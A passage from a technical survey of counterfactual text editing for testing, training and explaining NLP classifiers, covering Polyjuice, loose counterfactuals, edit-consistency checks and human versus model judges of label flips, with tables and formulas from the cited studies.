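Wu and colleagues tried Polyjuice on sentiment, NLI and question pairs from the website Quora, where the task is to say whether two questions ask the same thing. The selection rule depended on the use:

| Use | Edits selected | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast sets | Those with a new correct label | The model's accuracy falls |
| Training | Those that people have labelled, whether or not the label changed | Accuracy rises on unfamiliar data |
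| Explanation | Those where the model's answer defies its importance scores | People mispredict the model |
| Error analysis | All edits of a chosen kind | A pattern of errors appears |

**Contrast sets.** Crowdworkers saw an original and three edits, gave each edit its correct label and rejected any that were not fluent. To avoid near-duplicates, a program had picked the edits least like those it had already picked. The researchers then dropped the edits whose correct label had not changed, which were 40% to 63% of them, depending on the task. These are the percentages for the best publicly available model they tested on each task:

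| Task | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edits | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 93.8 | 84.9 | 76.1 |
| NLI | 91.6 | 72.3 | 56.4 |
| Question pairs | 87.5 | 75.3 | 61.1 |

The drops are at least comparable to those on hand-made contrast sets, where classifiers lost 9.8 points on average. Labelling took about 36 seconds per usable NLI edit, 70% less than the roughly two minutes needed to write one by hand. The saving is smaller for contrast sets, because the researchers discard the edits that keep their label. If they discard 40% to 63%, each remaining edit takes 60 to 97 seconds.

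For training, the researchers kept edits with unchanged labels. They added 2,000 labelled edits to 4,000 original sentiment texts, and fewer than 2,000 to 20,000 originals for each of the other tasks. They trained the comparison models on the same total number of texts, all original. The table gives selected results in percent.

| Test data | Originals only | With Polyjuice edits |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: same source as training data | 92.9 | 92.7 |
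| Sentiment: Yelp reviews | 90.0 | 90.1 |
| Sentiment: tweets (Senti140) | 88.9 | 90.7 |
| Sentiment: film reviews edited by crowdworkers | 86.5 | 89.7 |
| NLI: same source as training data | 85.7 | 85.3 |
| NLI: stress tests | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| NLI: DNC, a challenge set | 54.5 | 57.7 |
| Question pairs: same source as training data | 84.5 | 84.7 |
| Question pairs: PAWS, with scrambled word order | 37.0 | 38.7 |

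The edits helped mainly on text unlike the training data, and made little difference on ordinary reviews. The biggest gain in sentiment may be partly because Polyjuice had learned to edit from the same collection of crowdworkers' reviews. On PAWS, the model was still wrong more often than right. For NLI, Polyjuice's edits did about as well as the same number of handwritten ones, with 57.7% against 55.8% on DNC and 73.6% against 73.8% on hand-edited SNLI pairs. Accuracy on Amazon book reviews fell when the edits made up a large share of the training data.

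**Explanation.** A common way to explain a prediction is to score each word's importance. SHAP, a widely used method, estimates these scores by hiding words and measuring how the output changes. Wu and colleagues object that text with hidden words is unnatural, so the scores may not describe how the model treats real text. They therefore pair the scores with a few edits that contradict them.

For each word $t$, they compare its SHAP score $s(t)$ with the effect of actually changing it:

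$$D(t) = \frac{1}{|G_t|+1}\left[s(t) + \sum_{x'\in G_t}\frac{|p(x)-p(x')|}{n(x')}\right]$$

Here $G_t$ is the set of edits that change the word, $p$ is the model's probability for its original answer, and $n(x')$ is the number of words the edit changes. The surprise is $D(t) - s(t)$. Suppose "friend" has a score of 0.02. One edit changes only that word and lowers the probability by 0.9, and another changes two words and lowers it by 0.2, or 0.1 per word. Then $D$ is (0.02 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3 = 0.34 and the surprise is 0.32, so the score greatly understates how much the word matters. A large negative surprise means the score overstates it. The user sees an extreme edit of each kind.

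In one example, a model predicted with 98.2% confidence that "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" and "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" were duplicates. In the second question, "friend" had a low score and "depression" a high one, yet replacing "friend" with "woman" changed the prediction and replacing "in depression" with "suicidal" did not.

In one test, thirteen graduate students with experience of model explanations saw a question pair, the model's answer and the SHAP scores, and could try up to ten edits of their own. They then predicted the model's answers to six new edits. They were wrong on 45% of the surprising edits from Polyjuice, where guessing would be wrong on 50%, and made fewer mistakes on random Polyjuice edits. Surprising edits that two experts wrote by hand also misled the students often, but the experts needed up to two hours for 20 question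 pairs.

A high error rate is unsurprising, because the rule picks edits that contradict the scores the participants had just seen. Still, the errors show that the edits contained information the participants lacked even after they had experimented with the model themselves. The study did not test whether seeing such edits helps people predict the model's answers to other texts.

**Error analysis** is the best reason to keep edits that don't change the correct label. In one NLI item, the premise is "A woman is holding a baby by a window" and the hypothesis is "This woman is looking out the window". The correct label is "neutral", and negating the hypothesis doesn't change it. The model correctly answered "neutral" when the hypothesis used "is not looking", but it answered "contradiction" for "isn't looking" and "No woman is looking".

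To see which of these errors were general, the researchers negated hypotheses from 895 items that the model had correctly labelled neutral. A program grouped the edits into templates, preferring specific ones that covered many different originals. In this larger set, "not" and "n't" each changed the prediction to "contradiction" about 43% of the time, so the odd difference between them disappeared. Replacing a determiner such as "the" or "a" with "no" did so 92.8% of the time. That figure helps analysts choose which edits to inspect, but it is not an error rate, because "no" can create a real contradiction and some of the changed predictions are therefore correct.

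The results for "no" led the researchers to edit the subjects of sentences, and they found that the model often mishandled numbers. Changing the number in a hypothesis that followed from its premise should have broken the entailment, but the model changed its answer only 64.7% of the time. If the premise didn't state the number, the rate was 30.2%. The model accepted that "A boy and a girl gaze in a clothing store window" entails that three kids are looking in. It correctly kept its prediction every time the researchers added "at least" to the original number. A generator that returned only edits that changed the prediction would not have shown these errors or this correct behavior.

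### How general is the pool?

Polyjuice generates one pool of edits for every use, but each use still has its own definition of success, so the rule for selecting edits, rather than the generator, now determines what counts as a good counterfactual. These selection rules also need information that the pool doesn't contain, such as correct labels from people or importance scores from the model.

Wu and colleagues' pilot study also weakens the claim that generation can ignore the task. Randomly chosen edits improved training only for sentiment. For NLI and question pairs, they were not clearly more useful than the same number of extra original examples. The researchers suspected that Polyjuice lacked the knowledge to find the changes that matter, so they chose patterns themselves, such as prepositions in NLI, and put the blanks there. One such edit changed "His surfboard is beneath him" to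 "His surfboard is next to him". The training gains for NLI and question pairs come from these targeted edits. The error analysis also used targeted edits, first negations and then new subjects.

*Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (Balashankar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) offers a more direct comparison between selecting edits from a fixed pool and generating them for a particular classifier. Balashankar and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on Polyjuice edits, most of them labelled by a second classifier. Without any edits, the error rate was 20.0% on Amazon reviews and 15.7% on Yelp reviews. Selecting edits from the pool that the classifier was unsure about reduced the rates to 15.9% and 13.7%. Generating new edits that the classifier would be unsure about reduced them to 12.9% and 10.4%. Balashankar and colleagues conclude that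 generators like Polyjuice need to be evaluated within a task and its labels, as well as for fluency and diversity.

Training on the pool without selecting from it can produce poor models. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) trained detectors of sexism and hate speech on edits from several sources, assuming that every edit reversed the correct label. Polyjuice changed "I do not like female engineering teachers" to "I do not like female managers teachers", which is ungrammatical and still sexist. It returned nothing for 553 of 1,244 sexist texts. Detectors trained on its edits did poorly on new datasets, while those trained on handwritten edits did best, followed by those trained on ChatGPT's. This is not a fair test of Wu and colleagues' proposal, which relies on people to label the edits, but it shows how much the proposal depends on labelling and selection.

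Some uses also need edits that the pool rarely contains, such as the removal of references to Islam in Fryer and colleagues' fairness test. Estimating a causal effect can require several coordinated changes, but each control code specifies one kind of change.

### What later generators kept

*Tailor* (Ross, Wu and colleagues, 2021), by a team that included the lead researchers on MiCE and Polyjuice, kept the general-purpose aim. Its control codes name the parts of an event, such as who acts, on whom, where and when, so a user can turn "the doctor comforted the athlete" into "the athlete comforted the doctor". Every task uses the same generator, but the researchers write a separate recipe of edits for each one. When they recreated contrast sets for four tasks, 65% to 82% of the original examples had at least one suggested edit that changed the correct answer and needed at most minor fixes.

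Adding Tailor's edits to SNLI, which increased the training data by about 2%, raised accuracy from 64.7% to 70.5% on HANS, a test for models that assume shared words mean entailment. The gain came entirely from pairs without entailment, where accuracy rose from 30.5% to 59.7%, while accuracy on pairs with entailment fell from 99.0% to 81.3%.

With prompted language models, a separate instruction for each purpose has mostly replaced the shared pool. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) used the same models with separate prompts for explaining and testing classifiers. For explanation, they gave the model the classifier's predicted label and told it to make a minimal edit that would change that label. For testing, they gave it the correct label and told it to write a harder text with the same label, because nobody would be checking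 whether the label had changed. The test edits were not always harder for the classifier, which scored 93.4% on the original film reviews and 95.4% on GPT-4o's edits.

Other prompts are just as specific. *iFlip* prompts for a minimal edit that changes a classifier's answer to a particular new value, and Kehelella and Dutta prompt for a passage that supports a new answer and is otherwise unchanged. *CoCoGEC* (2026), which trains models to correct grammar, needs edits that keep the original mistakes and change the words around them. Polyjuice has no code for this kind of edit. Edits designed for one purpose can still serve another. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) uses edits designed as explanations to train a smaller model. But these edits all have to reverse a label, so they exclude the label-preserving edits that Wu and colleagues wanted to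 keep. A prompted language model is general-purpose in that it can write any of these edits, but the user has to define what counts as a successful edit first.

*LIME-LLM* (2026) also combines importance scores with natural edits, but it uses the edits to calculate the scores, in place of texts with deleted words. On a hate-speech dataset, its scores agreed better than the standard method's with the words people had marked as important (0.627 against 0.336, where 0.5 is chance). This is evidence that the scores look sensible to people, but only indirect evidence that they describe the model.

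Edits that should not change the answer now also serve as a baseline for other edits. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence instead changed 14.1% of its answers, so the gender swap had no clear effect beyond that of rewording. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant once they compared the edits with paraphrases. The method did detect bias in a test that asked models to infer people's occupations from their biographies.

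Yang and colleagues had a language model write these paraphrases instead of drawing them from a general pool. They expected longer edits to disturb a model more, so they asked for paraphrases that changed about the same share of tokens as the edit under test, and allowed up to 50 attempts for each.

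## How small and how varied the edits should be

Yang and colleagues matched only the length of their edits, but many researchers want the smallest edit that works. That preference is easy to defend for explanations, but the evidence is divided for training data.

### The case for small edits

The fewer words an edit changes, the clearer it is which of them changed the label, and Wang and colleagues see this as the value of counterfactuals. A short edit is easier to read because it differs from the original in only one or two places. Small edits also locate the decision boundary more precisely, as Kehelella and Dutta argue geometrically.

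*RePair* (2026) applies this reasoning to training search systems. When a system wrongly returns an item, the program edits the item just enough to make it match the query. For example, if a search for quick service returned the soup review, the program would change only "slow". The system then trains on two texts that differ only in what caused the error.

An edit must change few facts, but it can still change many words. To change the gender of a person in a short biography, the editor in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) replaces every pronoun, title and first name, and even names inside e-mail addresses. A smaller edit would leave contradictory signals about the person's gender. Edit distance is therefore only a rough measure of how many facts an edit changes.

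### Edited pairs against ordinary pairs

Kaushik and colleagues found that training on edited film reviews usually helped models with text from other websites. To find out whether edits also help with NLI, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining, on three sets of sentence pairs:

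- 1,700 original SNLI pairs;
- the same pairs together with Kaushik and colleagues' edits of them, 8,300 in all;
- 8,300 original SNLI pairs.

The models were tested on MNLI, which covers the same task as SNLI but draws its sentences from ten varied sources, whereas SNLI's premises all describe scenes. Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals improved accuracy, but the 8,300 ordinary pairs did just as well, so the edits helped no more than the same number of new examples.

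A likely reason is that edits repeat most of their originals' text. Each original in this collection has four edits (*PairCFR*, 2024), so each group of five training pairs shares much of its wording. Huang and colleagues counted 60,200 distinct four-word sequences in the ordinary pairs, 42,500 in the edited set of the same size and 21,500 in the small set.

Training on the edits also left the model more easily misled by one shortcut. In SNLI, words such as "no" and "not" often go with the label "contradiction". One test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged but may mislead a model that relies on negation words. The model trained on edits did worse on this test than either of the others, including the one with a fifth of the data. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction.

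They conclude that paying crowdworkers for such edits has no obvious value for collecting training data, assuming that an edit takes about as long to write as a new example. This argument is weaker now that programs write the edits and people only have to label them, though these cheaper edits can still be repetitive.

### A model learns what the editors changed

Training on edited pairs teaches a model to ignore words that the editors never touch, which is useful if those words are shortcuts. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, point out that the model also learns to ignore unedited words that matter.

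In their example, a premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis says that the two children near her are eating something. An editor can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, a model can learn to check only verbs, and it will then miss a wrong number.

Joshi and He make the argument precise with a simple model. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each text has robust features $x_r$, whose relation to the label never changes, and spurious features $x_s$, whose relation to the label may be different in new data:

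$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r, I), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s, I)$$

Positive texts thus have average feature values of $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$, negative texts have the opposite values, and each feature also has random noise with a variance of 1. A linear model predicts $y$ by multiplying the features by weights $w$ and adding up the results. If $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ both have length 1, least-squares training on unlimited original data gives

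$$\hat w = \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\mu_r,\; \tfrac{1}{3}\mu_s\right)$$

The model relies on the spurious features as much as on the robust ones, because nothing in the data tells them apart. Now suppose editors reverse every label and move all the robust features to the other side, leaving the spurious ones alone. Training on originals and edits together gives the ideal weights, which ignore the spurious features:

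$$w_{\text{inv}} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_r,\; 0\right)$$

But editors may change only some of the robust features, $x_{r1}$, and leave the others, $x_{r2}$, as they were. If $a = \lVert\mu_{r1}\rVert^2$ is the share of the robust signal that they edit, the weights become

$$\hat w_{\text{inc}} = \left(\tfrac{1}{1+a}\,\mu_{r1},\; 0,\; 0\right)$$

The model has learned to ignore the unedited robust features along with the spurious ones.

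Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference from the ideal model's output, on new data in which the spurious features are unrelated to the label. Without edits, the error is 1/6, or about 0.17. With incomplete edits, it is

$$\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

If the editors change a quarter of the robust signal, the error is 0.75/2.5 = 0.30, so the edits do harm. If they change three quarters, the error is 0.25/3.5, or about 0.07. Joshi and He state that incomplete edits are worse than none whenever $a$ is below about 0.767, but the formulas above, which follow from their assumptions, put the threshold at 0.5.

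### Which kinds of edit help with which tests

Real sentences don't come with labelled features, so Joshi and He sorted Kaushik and colleagues' NLI edits into six kinds, much like Polyjuice's control codes. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of one kind, then tested it on each kind separately. They trained the baseline on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

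| Training data | One word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| One word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

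Training on single-word replacements helped with that kind of edit but lowered accuracy on the other five kinds. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on phrase replacements was more useful for other kinds of edit, probably because phrase replacement is a broad category that includes many of them.

The same experiment on BoolQ's yes/no questions supports the theory less well. Models trained on word or phrase replacements had higher average accuracy than the baseline on all five kinds of edit tested. Only training on negation lowered accuracy on some of the other kinds of edit. The gains may have come from seeing any edited text in training, since every test item was itself an edit.

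Tests on MNLI avoid this problem because nobody edited its sentences. With the training set fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy rose as Joshi and He added more kinds of edit, and training on all the kinds together gave higher accuracy than training on ordinary pairs. But with more than about 2,000 training examples, ordinary pairs gave higher accuracy. This fits the explanation that new originals keep adding new kinds of evidence, while editors repeat the same kinds of change.

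The quality of the pretrained model mattered as well. BERT scored about the same on MNLI with edited data (60.2%) as with ordinary pairs (59.7%), but RoBERTa scored lower with edited data (70.0%) than with ordinary pairs (73.8%). A model that already picks up varied evidence from ordinary text may have little to gain from a narrow set of edits.

Joshi and He also confirmed Huang and colleagues' suspicion about negation. Among pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis, contradictions were more common in the edited data than in the originals. Training on edits reduced accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7% on ordinary MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions.

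Given these results, training data needs diverse edits, but self-BLEU doesn't measure the kind of diversity it needs. Ten edits that each replace the verb with a different one would score well but still teach a model to look only at verbs. Some later methods are designed to produce more varied edits. For example, *EXPLAIN, EDIT, GENERATE* (2023) generates linguistically diverse edits for checking claims against several pieces of evidence, and reports better results than earlier methods.

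### Loosening the edits

Another response is to stop asking for small edits. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, generate what they call loose counterfactuals, which keep the subject of a review and reverse its verdict but can rewrite everything else. Their method has three steps:

1. A program finds the words and phrases in the review that match entries in ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts. Most of these are nouns, such as "movie" and "plot devices", so words that express an opinion remain free to change.
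2. A version of GPT-2 that has trained only on text with the desired sentiment supplies the probability of each possible continuation.
3. A search algorithm, NeuroLogic, looks for a probable text that contains all the chosen concepts.

If $p_{\text{target}}$ is the probability under this GPT-2 model, $s$ is the opening words and $C_j(t)$ is 1 when text $t$ contains concept $j$ and 0 otherwise, the search approximates

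$$x' = \arg\max_t \; p_{\text{target}}(t \mid s) - \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(1-C_j(t)\bigr)$$

A large $\lambda$ heavily penalizes leaving out a concept. The looser version of the method starts from the first word of the original, while the tighter version starts from the longest opening that a classifier labels neutral.

In one example, a reviewer had to rent a Dreamcast to play a game but "can't wait to buy it for PS2". The tighter edit keeps most of the review and ends "can't recommend it for ps2 or xbox". In the looser edit, the game is "not nearly as good as the dreamcast ps2 version". An older program that swaps words for their antonyms only changes "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately" at the start, so the review stays positive.

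Howard and colleagues trained RoBERTa on film-review sentences with edits from different sources. The table shows its accuracy when every training set was the same size and every source supplied 2,203 edits.

| Edits in the training data | IMDb contrast sets | SST-2 film reviews | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 90.3 | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
| Antonym swaps | 89.4 | 89.2 | 77.6 | 94.2 | 91.0 |
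| Loose edits, tighter version | 90.0 | 92.0 | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 |
| Loose edits, looser version | 88.2 | 92.1 | 78.9 | 94.9 | 91.8 |
| Crowdworkers' minimal edits | 92.8 | 91.0 | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 |

The loose edits beat the crowdworkers' edits on SST-2 and, by less than half a point, on Yelp. They tied on Amazon and did worse on Twitter and the contrast sets. When Howard and colleagues used all the edits they had from each source, the loose edits also did slightly better on Amazon. The SST-2 result is the hardest to trust, because the GPT-2 models that wrote the loose edits had trained on all of SST-2, including its test set. The classifier therefore learned from the output of models that had seen the test reviews, though it probably never saw those reviews directly.

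It is also unclear whether looser edits caused the gains. Howard and colleagues generated several candidate edits for each review, then compared training on the most similar with training on the least similar. The more similar edits did better on contrast sets (89.3% against 88.4%), Twitter (77.7% against 77.0%) and Amazon (92.0% against 91.5%), and almost the same on Yelp. Removing the requirement to keep the concepts reduced accuracy on every test except ordinary IMDb reviews. They conclude that the best edits lie between minimal changes and unrelated new reviews.

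The loose edits were also no more varied by the paper's own measure. Distinct-2, the share of two-word sequences that are different from one another, was 0.45 for the tighter version and 0.38 for the looser one, against 0.49 for the crowdworkers' edits. The loose edits were more fluent, with perplexities of 12.7 and 14.1 compared with 19.3, but their labels were often wrong. In a blind check of a small sample, only about half of the edits from the tighter version had reversed the sentiment. Training on them still helped, which is surprising and makes it harder to say what the classifier learned from them.

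### Training studies with newer models

Kehelella and Dutta wrote in October 2026 that counterfactual data for fine-tuning large language models had received limited attention. Their comparison kept the number of training examples equal.

*Macro* reports mixed results with counterfactuals from Gemma 3 12B, a much larger model than those in the earlier studies. On two multilingual classification datasets, the paper's own counterfactuals improved accuracy consistently, while those from a comparison method lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%. So the quality of the edits mattered, although the study doesn't separate the effects of their size and variety. Fine-tuning on the original data had already produced most of the improvement over the untrained model, so any edits could add little more.

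According to *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, training with counterfactuals generally improved results on human-written counterfactuals for one of the same datasets. Such training should do well on this test because its items are also edits.

*Macro* and *iFlip* compare a model trained on originals and counterfactuals with one trained on the originals alone. The first model sees more data, so a gain could come from the extra examples rather than from their being counterfactuals. Huang and colleagues included their 8,300 ordinary pairs to rule out this explanation.

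### Sending a counterfactual back

A small edit may not be the smallest one that would have worked. Mayne and colleagues could find the smallest edit to a house description by checking every possible house, but this is impossible for ordinary text.

Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals*, found a partial check. They give a generator a text, take the counterfactual it writes and ask the generator to change the label again. The original text is one correct answer to this second request, so the return edit should never be longer than the first edit. If $g$ is the generator and $d$ the number of words changed, the inconsistency for text $x$ is

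$$\text{inc}(x) = \max\bigl(0,\; d(g(g(x)), g(x)) - d(g(x), x)\bigr)$$

The shortcut model answers "negative" when a review contains "but", as the soup review does. Suppose a generator flips the answer to "positive" by changing one word, "but" to "and". To flip it back, the generator produces "My wife loved the soup, but the staff was rude", which changes three words. The inconsistency is 3 − 1 = 2. The return edit was not minimal, because changing "and" back to "but" would have been enough.

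A positive inconsistency score proves that a generator missed a smaller edit, but a generator can score zero without finding the smallest edit. Suppose a generator makes three changes to produce "My wife loved the soup, and the staff was rude", and its return edit only changes "and" to "but". The inconsistency is max(0, 1 − 3) = 0, even though the first edit changed two words too many.

Researchers can repeat the process and average the increases in the number of words changed, counting any decrease as 0. If successive edits change 1, 3, 2 and 5 words, the increases are 2, 0 and 3, which average about 1.7 words.

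Filandrianos and colleagues tested MiCE, Polyjuice and TextFooler, a program that attacks classifiers by replacing influential words with near-synonyms. The table gives the average inconsistency, measured in words.

| | MiCE | Polyjuice | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, first return | 0.86 | 6.21 | 0.01 |
| Film reviews, average of nine steps | 4.73 | 2.22 | 0.49 |
| Newsgroup posts, first return | 11.11 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
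| Newsgroup posts, average of nine steps | 6.11 | 1.21 | 0.46 |

Polyjuice did badly on film reviews because it often deleted most of the text, cutting the average length from 204 tokens to 29. Its later edits to these shorter texts were more consistent.

MiCE's score on film reviews looks good after one return to the original label, but the average over the first two steps is 5.95, so the second increase in edit size alone averaged about 11 words. Leaving the original label again was much harder for MiCE than returning to it. Filandrianos and colleagues suggest that the return is easy because MiCE leaves traces of the original opinion in the text.

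TextFooler changed the predicted label of only 62% of the film reviews, while MiCE changed the label of all of them, so TextFooler's low scores don't make it the best generator. When an edit failed to change the label, the researchers kept it and continued from there. The original text has the same label as the failed edit, so it is no longer a correct answer to the next request, and the measure's guarantee no longer holds.

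The newsgroup results have a similar weakness. The posts belong to 20 groups, and MiCE always edits each post toward a particular one. If the return edit targets a third group, the original post is not a correct answer, so a longer return edit doesn't prove that MiCE missed a smaller one. The film reviews are the fairer test because they have only two labels.

### Specialised texts and the choice of distance

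All these studies count words or characters, which may suit film reviews better than medical reports or slang. Benoit Cea's master's thesis, *Counterfactual Explanations for Domain Specific NLP Systems* (2026), tests this idea with MMiCE, a multilingual version of MiCE. When several edits change the prediction, MMiCE can choose among them by character-level Levenshtein distance, by the cosine similarity of the texts' embeddings, or by MAUVE, a score that compares the overall distribution of the edited texts with that of the originals. Benoit Cea expected MAUVE to give more natural edits because it adapts to the language of each domain.

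The table shows the average perplexity of the edits over the settings tested, where lower is better.

| Selection by | English film reviews | Chilean tweets | Spanish radiology reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance | 322 | 2,177 | 339 |
| Cosine similarity | 324 | 1,822 | 342 |
| MAUVE | 325 | 1,953 | 347 |
| (Original texts) | 256 | 1,072 | 166 |

The best support for the idea comes from the tweets, which the classifier labelled as hate speech or not. With Spanish instructions, perplexity was 1,443 for MAUVE and 2,575 for Levenshtein distance. With English instructions, the order reversed, with 2,464 for MAUVE and 1,778 for Levenshtein distance. On radiology reports, the most specialised texts, Levenshtein distance gave the most fluent edits on average but changed the prediction least often.

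Benoit Cea concludes that the results only partly support the hypothesis, and suggests that MAUVE needs embeddings trained on medical language. The figures are also unstable. For the best setting on tweets, perplexity was 659 in a trial with 100 texts and 1,443 in one with 1,000. No doctors or other readers judged the edits, and perplexity does not measure whether an edit changed more of the meaning than necessary. Whether specialised domains need a different measure of edit size is still unknown.

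### What each use requires

| Use | Size of the edit | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | Small enough to show which change the model missed | Many kinds of change, because each tests a different skill |
| Training a model | Moderate edits may work as well as minimal ones | Many kinds of change, made to many different originals |
| Explaining a prediction | As small as possible while still readable | One edit can be enough, though alternatives may show other causes |
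| Checking a model's account of itself | Close to the smallest edit that changes its answer | Many inputs, with one edit for each |
| Looking for unfair treatment | Every signal of the group, and nothing else | Several names or wordings for each group |
| Estimating a causal effect | Everything that follows from the changed fact | Many originals, so that the average is reliable |

For training, nobody has yet separated the effect of the edits' size from that of their variety. Joshi and He varied the kinds of edit but did not hold their length constant. Howard and colleagues varied how closely the edited texts resembled the originals, but not the kinds of edit, and many of their labels were wrong.

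A better experiment would start from one set of originals and produce four sets of edits: small edits of one kind, small edits of many kinds, large edits of one kind and large edits of many kinds. People would confirm every label. A separate group of models would train on each set, and a fifth group would train on the same total number of ordinary texts. All the models would be tested on unedited text from other sources and on contrast sets written by different editors. Researchers would have to repeat this with current models and several amounts of data, because the benefit of edits shrank with more data and with better pretraining. If Joshi and He are right, edits of many kinds should work better than edits of one kind, whatever their size. If ordinary texts do just as well, edits are worth using for training only when they cost less than new examples.

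## Who decides whether the label has changed

Having people confirm every label, as this experiment would, is expensive, so most researchers use a model instead and report a flip rate. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* describes the flip rate as the main measure of whether counterfactuals are valid. Researchers use the same score for training data and for explanations, and which label it measures depends on the model used to judge the flip.

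### One edit, several verdicts

Llama 3 70B had to turn a baseball report into a business story. In the original, the pitcher Randy Johnson strikes out 14 batters and the Arizona Diamondbacks end a losing streak. In the edit, Johnson "struck out 14 deals", the losing streak is "in the stock market", and the team beats the New York Mets in the "National Exchange".

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, gave this edit to a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its reasoning first treated the story as sports, then took "National Exchange" to mean a stock exchange. It answered "business", so the edit succeeded with this model as the judge. A reader who has heard of Randy Johnson would probably still answer "sports", in which case the edit fails. Someone who knows nothing about baseball might go by the words "stock market" and answer "business".

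Two classifiers trained for the same task can disagree just as much about whether an edit changed the label. In *iFlip*, Llama 3.3 70B edited the premises of SNLI sentence pairs in response to a plain prompt. The edits changed BERT's answer in 40.2% of cases and RoBERTa's in 75.9%. Both figures correctly measure how often the edits explain each classifier, but neither measures how good Llama is at changing the correct label. Edits can also change BERT's answer more often than RoBERTa's. When a program kept revising news articles and stopped if BERT's answer changed, the edits worked on BERT in 80.2% of cases but on RoBERTa in only 53.6%.

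A classifier can even reject edits that people have checked. In *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024) tested a fine-tuned classifier on Kaushik and colleagues' handwritten NLI edits. It gave the intended label to only 59.1% of the edited premises and 79.8% of the edited hypotheses. Most of the missing flips must therefore be the classifier's mistakes. On film reviews, the classifier counted 81.2% of experts' edits as flips, compared with 95.5% of edits by a Mistral model, which had changed more than three times as much of the text. A generator can therefore score higher than experts by making cruder edits.

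### Fifteen models and ninety people

*Truth or Twist?* tests which model best replaces a human judge. Five generators from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families edited news articles, film-review sentences and SNLI pairs, using two prompting methods. The study used 15 judge models, seven for each generator, and grouped them by their relation to the generator. Ninety native English speakers each labelled 15 counterfactuals, and at least two people labelled each text.

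The table shows the flip rates, in percent, for edits by Qwen2.5-14B with one of the two methods.

| Judge | Relation to the generator | News | Film reviews | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Same model | 58 | 93 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation: a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 | 64 | 96 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Same family | 69 | 98 | 80 |
| BERT | Independent, fine-tuned on the dataset | 27 | 87 | 73 |
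| RoBERTa | Independent, fine-tuned on the dataset | 27 | 87 | 58 |
| Phi-4 | Independent, not fine-tuned | 71 | 93 | 87 |
| Mistral Large | Independent, not fine-tuned | 62 | 93 | 82 |
| People | | 84 | 58 | 100 |

Across all generators and datasets, independent judges that had not been fine-tuned on the dataset matched people most often. Even the best judges differed from people by 22.78 percentage points on average. The paper's table is consistent only if each difference is the human rate minus the judge's rate, so a positive number means that the judge counted fewer flips than people did. In the table above, BERT's difference is about +58 on news and about −29 on film reviews.

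Wang, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a fully automatic pipeline may be inadequate for training data. The size of the gap supports this conclusion, but their ranking of the judges is much less certain. On the sets that people labelled, an independent judge without fine-tuning came closest, alone or tied, in 12 of the 30 combinations of method, generator and dataset. Chance alone would give eight or nine, because two of the seven judges in each combination were independent and not fine-tuned.

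The human figures are also uncertain. Each is based on 45 texts, so a rate of 58% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Agreement between participants, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With two equally common labels, that would mean agreeing on about 78% of texts. Yet the human flip rate on NLI was 100% for every generator and both methods. That is hard to believe, since even Kaushik and colleagues' handwritten NLI edits included some failures. The researchers suspect that inserted keywords swayed the participants. If so, the judge "closest to people" on NLI is the one that counts the most flips, whether or not the labels really changed.

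The instructions may have added to the confusion, because they said the study was about simulating a model's behaviour but then asked for the most appropriate label. Some participants may have given the label they expected from a model instead of the one they thought correct.

Matching flip rates also don't guarantee matching judgments. If two judges have flip rates $p$ and $q$, the share of texts on which they agree can be anywhere in the range

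$$|p + q - 1| \;\le\; \text{agreement} \;\le\; 1 - |p - q|$$

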